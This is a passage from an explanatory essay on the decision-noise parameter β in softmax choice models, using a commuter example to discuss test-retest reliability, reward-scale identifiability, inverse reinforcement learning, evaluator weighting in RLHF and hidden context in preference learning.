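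The results across tasks were much weaker. Several models had a parameter that acts like β, and the strongest correlation between any two of these was 0.23. Estimating the two tasks in one model raised it to 0.35, so a person's β in one task accounted for about 12 percent of the variation in β in the other. Pike and colleagues also grouped all the parameters by the ability they were supposed to measure, but this fitted the second session's data no better than grouping them by task, and neither grouping fitted well.

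Smaller studies also suggest that β depends on the setting. *The interpretation of computational model parameters depends on the context* reports that the same people's fitted parameters differed significantly between three learning tasks. In *Reliability assessment of temporal discounting measures in virtual reality environments*, people chose between smaller payments soon and larger ones later, once in a laboratory and twice in virtual reality. How much they discounted later payments, the measure of what they wanted, was very stable, with a reliability of 0.91. But β, the measure of their noise, was higher in a neutral virtual setting than in either the laboratory or a virtual gambling venue.

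However, β is sometimes the more stable of the two. In *Test-retest reliability of behavioral and computational measures of advice taking under volatility*, decision noise had a reliability of 0.56, while most of the other parameters were below 0.5. Together, these studies suggest that people who are consistent in one task tend to be consistent when they repeat it, but that this is a weak predictor of how consistent they will be in a different task.

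### Forecasting without choosing a reading

An observer who only wants to forecast choices under the same conditions can fit β without deciding what it measures. As in the forecasting game, the log loss depends only on the average trip, so it is the same for a careless commuter and one who follows the weather if their average trips are the same.

The same error in β also raises the loss by the same amount in both cases. With travel time as the only feature, a value ten times too low raises the average loss from 0.975 to 1.074 nats per trip, which is still slightly better than giving every route the same probability. A value ten times too high raises it to 3.84. So the advice to err on the low side holds for this commuter, at least for forecasting, even though the commuter never makes a mistake.

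Ghosal and colleagues provide some evidence that fitting β can help when the formula is wrong. They simulated people with systematic biases, whose behaviour did not follow the formula for any β. Fitting β improved the inferred rewards for people who cared too little about the future and for people who focused too much on the most intense moments, but not for people who were too optimistic. The fitted β also varied more between rewards for the optimists than for the short-sighted people, so an observer couldn't safely reuse the optimists' β for a new reward. A β that hardly varies doesn't guarantee accurate inferences either, since with extreme short-sightedness the fitted model still did worse than one that included the bias.

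Some decisions are also the same under either interpretation of β. A robot that cannot predict where a pedestrian will step should leave more room, whether the pedestrian is careless or the robot has failed to detect a puddle. This is the strongest argument for fitting β in practice, and it explains why the robotics researchers can treat β as a measure of confidence without settling what makes it high or low.

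### Judging, correcting and weighing people

Other uses of β, such as ranking people by how rational they are, depend on the behavioural reading. Suppose a second commuter follows the same weather rule in a city where it rains one day in ten instead of three in ten. This commuter averages 22 minutes and gets a β of 0.172, nearly three times the first commuter's, although neither ever makes a mistake. Ranking people by β is reasonable when everyone faces the same options and the observer knows all the relevant features, as in the timed puzzles. Given the results from Pike and colleagues, even that ranking may apply only to the task that produced it.

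The same condition applies to correcting people's mistakes. An observer who thinks the first commuter is careless might set a navigation app to choose the 20-minute route every day. Over ten days, the commuter would save 60 minutes of travel but get wet three times. If getting wet once is as bad as 30 minutes of travel, the commuter ends up the equivalent of 30 minutes worse off. On the epistemic reading, a low β gives the observer no reason to overrule anyone, because it may only mean that the observer's forecast is poor.

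Reusing β in a new setting requires evidence that it transfers there. The games suggest that instead of copying a single number, it is better to learn how β depends on the situation, such as how hard the options are to compare, and then predict it for the new case. This still assumes that the observer's features are equally good in both settings. β also has units, so a β per minute can't be applied to a choice between tokens, and Pitis calls any claim about the right temperature "vacuous" unless someone has fixed the scale of the reward.

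Developers of language models can use β to give less weight to noisy evaluators. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), the usual model sets β to 1 for everyone. Some researchers instead estimate β for each evaluator or question, which requires seeing how evaluators respond when the reward is known. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) lowers β for individual comparisons where a bias is expected to have made the answer less reliable.

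Suppose one evaluator with a β of 2 prefers response A, and two evaluators with a β of 0.5 prefer response B. Maximum likelihood then gives A a reward 0.47 higher than B's. If all three had a β of 1, it would give B a reward 0.69 higher than A's. Adjusting for β lets one evaluator with a high β outvote two with a low β, which is sensible if the low values come from inattention.

But an evaluator can also get a low β by responding to something the reward model leaves out. The two who preferred B may have noticed a factual error in A, just as the commuter noticed the rain. Giving them less weight would then discard the information most useful for improving the model. Before giving an evaluator less weight, developers could repeat some of the questions. Random slips should vary between attempts, while a consistent preference that the model cannot explain is a reason to look for a missing feature.

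## What the size of the inferred reward means

Giving one evaluator more weight than another only makes sense if somebody can separate that evaluator's β from the reward. Choices alone do not allow this. Under the formula, the odds of route a over route b are exp(β(r(a) − r(b))). If every reward is c times as large and β is c times as small, the exponent becomes

(β/c)(c·r(a) − c·r(b)) = β(r(a) − r(b)),

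so every probability stays the same. Any record of trips is then equally likely under both descriptions of the commuter, and a longer record cannot help. An observer who uses Bayes' rule learns about the product, but for any given product, the observer's beliefs about how it splits stay what they were before the first trip.

The same holds for choices made in stages, where the value of a later situation is (1/β) log Σ exp(βQ). At the last stage, multiplying the rewards by c and dividing β by c multiplies this value by c. Every Q one stage earlier is then also multiplied by c, and the same reasoning applies at each earlier stage, back to the first choice. Pitis calls this a duality between β and reward scale, and notes that none of the axiom systems for the formula determines β.

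The choices fix the product β·r up to an additive constant. If two descriptions give every route the same probability, their values of β·r can differ only by a constant shared by all routes. The zero point of the reward is therefore also arbitrary.

### What stays unknown even if β is known

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that, for choices made in stages, the inferred reward can still vary in exactly two ways even when the observer knows β, if the reward can be any function of the situation, the action and what happens next.

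One is to move reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the average. On the earlier bridge road, rewards of −20 for an open bridge and −40 for a closed one average −30, since the two are equally likely. Rewards of −40 for an open bridge and −20 for a closed one also average −30, though they imply that the driver prefers to find it closed. Both versions predict the same choice between this road and one that always takes 30 minutes. But if repairs keep the bridge open nine days in ten, the bridge road's average reward is −22 under the first version and −38 under the second, so the bridge road is the better choice under the first and the 30-minute road is better under the second.

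The other freedom, potential shaping, moves reward from one time to another. If the driver discounts each day's reward by a factor of 0.9, 9 extra units today and 10 fewer tomorrow cancel out, because 0.9 × 10 = 9. An observer can add this pair to the reward for reaching some situation without changing any predicted choice. If the discount factor then changes to 0.95, the pair is worth −0.5. The observer could equally have used 9,000 and 10,000, and that pair would now be worth −500, which could outweigh everything the driver cares about.

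The paper therefore finds no guarantee that a reward learned in one environment will work in another, however similar the two are. It measures the distance between rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that they rank all possible plans in the same order. Some rewards that fit equally well in the first environment are at distance 1 in the second. This worst case depends on allowing any reward. If the observer assumes that a minute of travel always counts the same, that rules out the driver who hopes for a closed bridge. The features then supply the missing information, so the quality of the conclusion depends on the quality of the features.

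### Errors in β and errors in everything else

If the observer assumes the wrong β, the inferred reward is too large or too small by a constant factor, but it still ranks every plan correctly. The paper proves that this is the only error in the exponential model that always preserves the full ranking. The ranking is preserved even if the true β depends on what the person wants, as long as β is the same in every situation.

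A person's β can vary between situations. Suppose a commuter dislikes travel equally all week but has a β of 0.1 per minute on weekdays and 0.05 at weekends. An observer who assumes a single β will conclude that the commuter finds a minute of weekday travel twice as bad as a minute of weekend travel.

An observer who wants only to find the best plan can tolerate more errors. The observer will find it if the person takes the best action more often than any other in every situation and takes each of the others at least occasionally. The earlier commuter who chose routes in proportion to one over their travel time meets this condition. Suppose this commuter's reward is minus the travel time, so each extra ten minutes lowers it by the same amount. An observer who fits a separate reward to each route with the exponential formula finds a gap of 0.405 between the 20- and 30-minute routes and 0.288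 between the 30- and 40-minute routes. The observer correctly ranks the fastest route best, but would also conclude that the commuter prefers an even chance of 20 or 40 minutes to a certain 30, when the commuter values them equally.

Small changes in behaviour can also reverse the inferred reward. Someone who takes the first of two routes on 51 days out of 100 may take it on 49 of the next 100. The fitted gap moves only from 0.04 to −0.04, but once the observer discards the scale, these are opposite rewards. The paper proves that no continuous model of behaviour can prevent this. Because the problem arises for rewards close to zero, the paper suggests considering only rewards above some minimum size. With the exponential formula, the observer would have to fix β first, since otherwise any reward can be made arbitrarily large by adjusting β to compensate.

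### Eighty percent against twenty

The size of the reward can mean more on the behavioural reading. If someone chooses a over b 80 percent of the time, the odds are 4 to 1, so β times the reward gap is ln 4, or 1.39. If β is fixed and the same for all of this person's choices, a larger log-odds means a stronger preference. The reward gap equals 21.7 minutes of travel if β is 0.064 per minute, but 2.2 minutes if β is 0.64.

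Economists studied this idea long before anyone applied it to machine learning. Davidson and Marschak (1958), in *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory*, define a utility function u by the rule that a person chooses a over b at least as often as c over d if and only if

u(a) − u(b) ≥ u(c) − u(d).

Moving b and c across the inequality gives u(a) − u(c) ≥ u(b) − u(d). So if such a function exists, anyone who chooses a over b at least as often as c over d must also choose a over c at least as often as b over d. This is called the quadruple condition.

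*Stochastic Choice and Cardinal Utility* (Debreu, 1958) gives conditions under which the function does exist. As Davidson and Marschak restate them, the quadruple condition must hold and there must be no gaps among the options. For example, if the person chooses *b* over *a* 60 percent of the time and *c* over *a* 80 percent of the time, there must be another option that they choose over *a* 70 percent of the time. How often the person chooses *x* over *z* must also depend continuously on how often they choose *x* over *y* and *y* over *z*. Three routes are too few to meet these conditions, but a range of travel times could be enough. When the conditions hold, the utility function is unique except for its zero and unit.

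Debreu's result does not need the exponential. The observer can measure a gap by finding a midpoint, an option m such that the person chooses a over m as often as they choose m over b. The gap from a to b is then twice the gap from a to m, whatever curve turns gaps into probabilities. The exponential adds a prediction about the probabilities themselves. If the person chooses a over m 80 percent of the time, and m over b equally often, the exponential predicts that they will choose a over b 94.1 percent of the time. A bell curve predicts 95.4 percent.

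The method fails when people always make the same choice. Davidson and Marschak point out that people always take six cents over five and always take thousands of dollars over nothing. By the definition, these two gaps in utility would be equal, which is absurd. Davidson and Marschak therefore exclude choice probabilities of 0 and 1. Once the observer knows the weather, this also excludes the commuter who follows the weather rule.

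### Is a larger gap a stronger preference?

For much of the twentieth century, most economists held that choices reveal only how a person ranks the options. Baccelli and Mongin (2016), in *Choice-based cardinal utility*, examine the philosopher Patrick Suppes's attempts to infer more than a ranking from choices, including from choice probabilities. They distinguish the claim that a utility function is unique except for its zero and unit from the claim that its differences represent how much more the person wants one thing than another. Economists often treated the two as one.

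The first claim can depend on how one writes the model. For example, Baccelli and Mongin note that if expected utility represents someone's ranking of gambles, so does the exponential of expected utility. The utility function is unique only if one has already decided to use expected utility itself. Similarly, one can write odds of 4 to 1 as a difference of 1.39 between rewards or as a ratio of 4 between the positive numbers in Luce's rule. The data do not determine whether the person wants the first option "1.39 more" or "four times as much".

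The second claim requires that wavering depend only on strength of preference, but it may also depend on how hard the options are to compare. A person may go back and forth for weeks between jobs in two cities, even though much depends on the choice, and never hesitate to take an extra five cents. Agranov and Ortoleva's subjects wavered mostly over lotteries that were hard to compare. Log-odds are therefore most credible as a measure of strength of preference for options that are about equally easy to compare, such as routes that differ only in travel time.

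On the epistemic reading, a reward difference of 1.39 means that the observer considers one option four times as probable as the other. A fitted weight measures how quickly the forecast probability falls as the feature rises, and a larger weight means that the feature is more useful for prediction. For the commuter with a weight of −0.064, knowing the average travel time reduces the expected log loss from 1.099 to 0.975 nats per trip. A weight of −0.128 would reduce it to 0.713, so doubling the weight would roughly triple the reduction.

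### Two commuters

A second commuter with the same three routes and a fitted weight of −0.128 would average 23.2 minutes, compared with 26 for the first. The second commuter may dislike travel twice as much as the first, or may dislike it equally and choose with half as much noise. It may also be that the observer's features describe the second commuter better. For example, someone who follows the weather rule where it rains on 16 percent of days, instead of 30 percent, would also average 23.2 minutes and get the same weight.

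A second feature helps separate these explanations. Suppose some routes have tolls, and the first commuter's fitted weight on tolls is −0.128 per dollar. A dollar then counts as much as two minutes. Since θ = βw for both features, β cancels when the observer divides one weight by the other.

| | Weight per minute | Weight per dollar | Minutes per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| First commuter | −0.064 | −0.128 | 2 |
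| Second commuter, if only β is twice as large | −0.128 | −0.256 | 2 |
| Second commuter, if only the dislike of travel is twice as large | −0.128 | −0.128 | 1 |

If the ratio is 1, the second commuter would pay a dollar to save a minute, while the first would pay 50 cents. If the ratio is 2, they make the same trade-offs. But the second might care twice as much about both time and money, and no choice among routes could distinguish this from a β twice as large.

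### When ratios survive

β cancels from the ratio only if it is the same for both features. It would not cancel if, for instance, the observer learned the weight on time from weekday trips and the weight on tolls from weekend trips, and the commuter was more careful during the week. Reward must also be a weighted sum of the features, or else the ratio will depend on which trips the observer recorded.

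Interpreting the ratios does not require the commuter to randomise. In the economists' version of the formula, the chooser is deterministic, and a higher β means that the unseen parts of the reward vary less. The ratio still measures a trade-off the commuter would accept, as long as those unseen parts are unrelated to time and tolls and have the distribution the formula assumes.

Hidden factors that correlate with a feature distort the ratio. Suppose the commuter dislikes paying a dollar as much as losing three minutes, but each dollar of toll also buys a smoother road surface worth one minute. An observer who does not record the surface will find a ratio of two. The weather causes a similar problem. The sheltered route is also the slowest, so the weight on travel time partly reflects the commuter's dislike of rain.

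On a purely epistemic reading, a ratio of two means that an extra dollar lowers a route's forecast probability by the same factor as two extra minutes. This may summarize the records well even if the commuter would refuse to trade a dollar for two minutes. When the observer's features explain every choice perfectly, the records may set only a lower limit on the ratio, as with the commuter for whom getting wet is worse than 20 minutes of travel.

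### Decisions that depend on the scale

Whether an unknown scale is a problem depends on what somebody will do with the reward.

| Use of the reward | Effect of multiplying it by 10 |
|---|---|
| Choosing the best option for one person | None |
| Choosing the gamble with the highest expected reward | None |
| Subtracting a penalty for the variance of the reward | Can change the choice |
| Weighing the reward against a cost in other units | Can change the choice |
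| Adding rewards across people | Can change the choice if it affects only some of them |

Gleave and Toyer write that differences in scale can be ignored because they never change the best policy. This is true for a machine that only maximises the inferred reward. It is also true when the machine chooses between gambles by their expected reward, but then the relative sizes of the gaps between rewards must be right. If we know only that someone prefers 20 minutes to 30 and 30 to 40, we can't tell whether they would accept an even chance of 20 or 40 instead of a certain 30.

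Scale does matter for a more cautious decision maker. Suppose a navigation app subtracts 0.01 times the variance from the expected reward. With reward in minutes, the bridge road has an expected reward of −30 and a variance of 100, so its score is −31, which beats a road that always takes 32 minutes. If each minute counts as 10 units, the expected reward is −300 and the variance is 10,000, so the bridge road scores −400 and the other road −320. The app now recommends the other road because its designers changed the units without adjusting the 0.01 coefficient.

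Developers of language models face this problem when they set τ, the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Suppose the starting model gives two responses equal chances and 80 percent of people prefer the first. The fitted reward gap is then 1.39, and with τ = 1 the trained model gives the first response 80 percent of the time. Doubling the reward or halving τ raises this to 94.1 percent, while doubling both leaves it at 80 percent. Pitis concludes that tuning the reward scale and the penalty separately is redundant, because only their ratio affects the resulting policy. Whether a given τ is a strong or weak penalty therefore depends on the scale of the reward.

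Adding rewards across people raises a harder problem. For example, a city might be able to afford only one of two road improvements, which would save the first commuter 15 minutes a trip or the second commuter 10. If the planner sets β to 1 for both and adds up the fitted rewards, the first project is worth 0.96 and the second 1.28, so the second wins. But if the second commuter dislikes a minute of travel just as much as the first and only chooses more consistently, the first project is better, and the planner would have favoured the second commuter for being predictable.

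### One reward for hidden differences

A fitted reward is even harder to interpret when it combines choices that people made for different reasons. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's preferences but is missing from the data. Examples include who the evaluators are, what instructions they followed and, for the commuter, the weather.

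Suppose an app has to choose one route for the commuter to take every day. If getting wet is as bad as 30 minutes of travel, the fast 20-minute route is better than the sheltered one by 20 minutes on dry days and worse by 10 on wet days, so it is better by 11 minutes on average. If getting wet is as bad as 90 minutes, the fast route is worse by 70 minutes on wet days and by 7 on average. In both cases, the commuter takes the fast route 70 percent of the time and the sheltered route 30 percent. An observer who fits a reward to these choices without knowing the weather therefore infers the same gap in both cases, 0.85 in favour of the fast route.

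Siththaranjan and colleagues show that in such cases, a single reward fitted to comparisons with the Bradley-Terry model ranks responses by their Borda count, if evaluators compare every pair equally often. A response's Borda count, a score from voting theory, is its average chance of winning against the alternatives. This ranking can differ from one based on the average of people's utilities, because the Borda count measures how often a response wins and may not reflect how much better people find it.

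They illustrate the danger with a chatbot that advises applicants to American universities. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are for low-income students. Training on everybody's preferences makes the chatbot mention the grants less, which helps most users slightly but may seriously harm the students who need the money.

Suppose 60 percent of users prefer the other content by 1 unit and 40 percent prefer to hear about grants by 10 units, so the average reward is 3.4 units higher for grants. If everyone chooses by the exponential formula with β = 1, the other content wins 43.9 percent of comparisons, and the fitted reward is only 0.25 higher for grants. If β is 5, the other content wins 59.6 percent of comparisons and has the higher fitted reward. Without any noise, it would win 60 percent. More consistent answers therefore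 make the result worse, because the users' inconsistency was the only evidence of how little the majority cared.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose learning a distribution of utilities for each response instead of a single number. Developers can take a wide distribution as a sign that evaluators disagree or that something is missing from the data. In their experiments with language models, the method detected hidden context in comparisons that mixed helpfulness with harmlessness. Using the distributions to choose more cautiously also made the models less vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. But the distribution comes from comparisons, so it cannot recover a difference in strength of preference that the comparisons do not reflect. The commuter's 70 and 30 percent would be the same whether getting wet was as bad as 30 minutes or 90.

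### Asking about gambles

Choices over gambles are one source of further evidence. Baccelli and Mongin show how they reveal utility differences. If someone prefers an even chance of w or z to an even chance of y or x, expected utility implies

½u(w) + ½u(z) > ½u(y) + ½u(x),

and therefore u(w) − u(x) > u(y) − u(z). An observer could ask the commuter to choose between a certain 30 minutes and an even chance of 20 or 40. Indifference would mean that the two ten-minute gaps are equal.

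Pitis uses gambles in this way to give rewards a scale before applying the exponential formula. For the commuter, the observer could define the gap between 20 and 40 minutes as one unit and use gambles to place every other travel time on that scale. The log-odds would then give a β per unit, and the observer could check whether equal gaps on the scale go with equal odds. However, the observer chose the unit for this commuter, and cannot use it to tell whether a 20-minute gap matters more to somebody else. Someone who refuses the gamble may also dislike risk, in which case their answers are a poor guide to how much they mind each minute.

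Even collecting such answers can be difficult. For an experiment published in 1957, Davidson, Suppes and the psychologist Sidney Siegel needed an event that people considered exactly as likely to happen as not. Baccelli and Mongin recount that some subjects preferred betting on one side of a coin over the other, or had a preference between odd and even numbers, so the experimenters eventually used a die with the meaningless syllables ZEJ and ZOJ on its faces. The data did not settle whether people maximise expected utility.

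### Asking what people would give up

Suppes and Muriel Winet had earlier suggested methods that do not involve chance. Someone who owns two things could state how much they would pay, or how long they would work, to replace each with something better. The observer might compare the most the commuter would pay to shorten a 40-minute trip to 30 minutes with the most they would pay to shorten a 30-minute trip to 20.

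The answers measure both gaps in dollars, without using β. Baccelli and Mongin point out that this assumes the person's ranking of amounts of money does not depend on what else they have. For the answers to measure gaps in reward, a dollar must also be worth about the same in both cases. That is reasonable for small sums and one commuter, but less so for comparisons between people, since a rich commuter may pay more for ten minutes only because a dollar means less to them.

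### Timing the decisions

Response times may also indicate how far apart two options are, because people tend to decide faster when one is clearly better. In a common psychological model, noisy evidence builds up until it reaches a threshold for one option. Suppose two people both choose the faster route 80 percent of the time, but one takes a second to decide and the other takes four. In the simplest version of the model, evidence builds up twice as fast for the first person, whose threshold is half as high. Their log-odds are the same because the second person makes up for slower evidence by being more careful. The observer still cannot be sure that the first person cares more, since the observer can only infer how fast the evidence builds up relative to its noise.

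*Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2021) uses response times to address the more basic question of whether the option someone chooses more often is the one they prefer on average. Choice frequencies cannot answer this without an assumption about the noise. As shown above, either route could be better on average for the commuter who takes the fast route on 70 percent of days.

They assume only that a larger difference in utility leads to a faster decision, and prove that a person prefers a to b if, for every length of time, the person has chosen a within that time at least as often as b. Suppose the commuter decides each morning after looking at the sky. If getting wet is as bad as 30 minutes of travel, the utility gap is 20 minutes on dry days and 10 on wet days. The dry-day choices are then both faster and more frequent, so the decision times confirm a preference for the fast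 route. If getting wet is as bad as 90 minutes, the quickest decisions are for the sheltered route. The condition then fails for both routes, so the observer has reason not to trust the 70 percent.

Response times can therefore distinguish two cases that produce the same choices. They are less useful for comparing people, who also differ in reading speed, caution and practice. To add the two commuters' rewards, the planner still has to decide what to value equally, such as a minute or a dollar. If the first commuter would pay 50 cents to save a minute and the second would pay a dollar, counting minutes equally favours a project that saves the first commuter 15 minutes over one that saves the second commuter 10. Counting dollars equally favours the second commuter's project, because the time it saves is worth $10.00, compared with $7.50 for the first commuter's.
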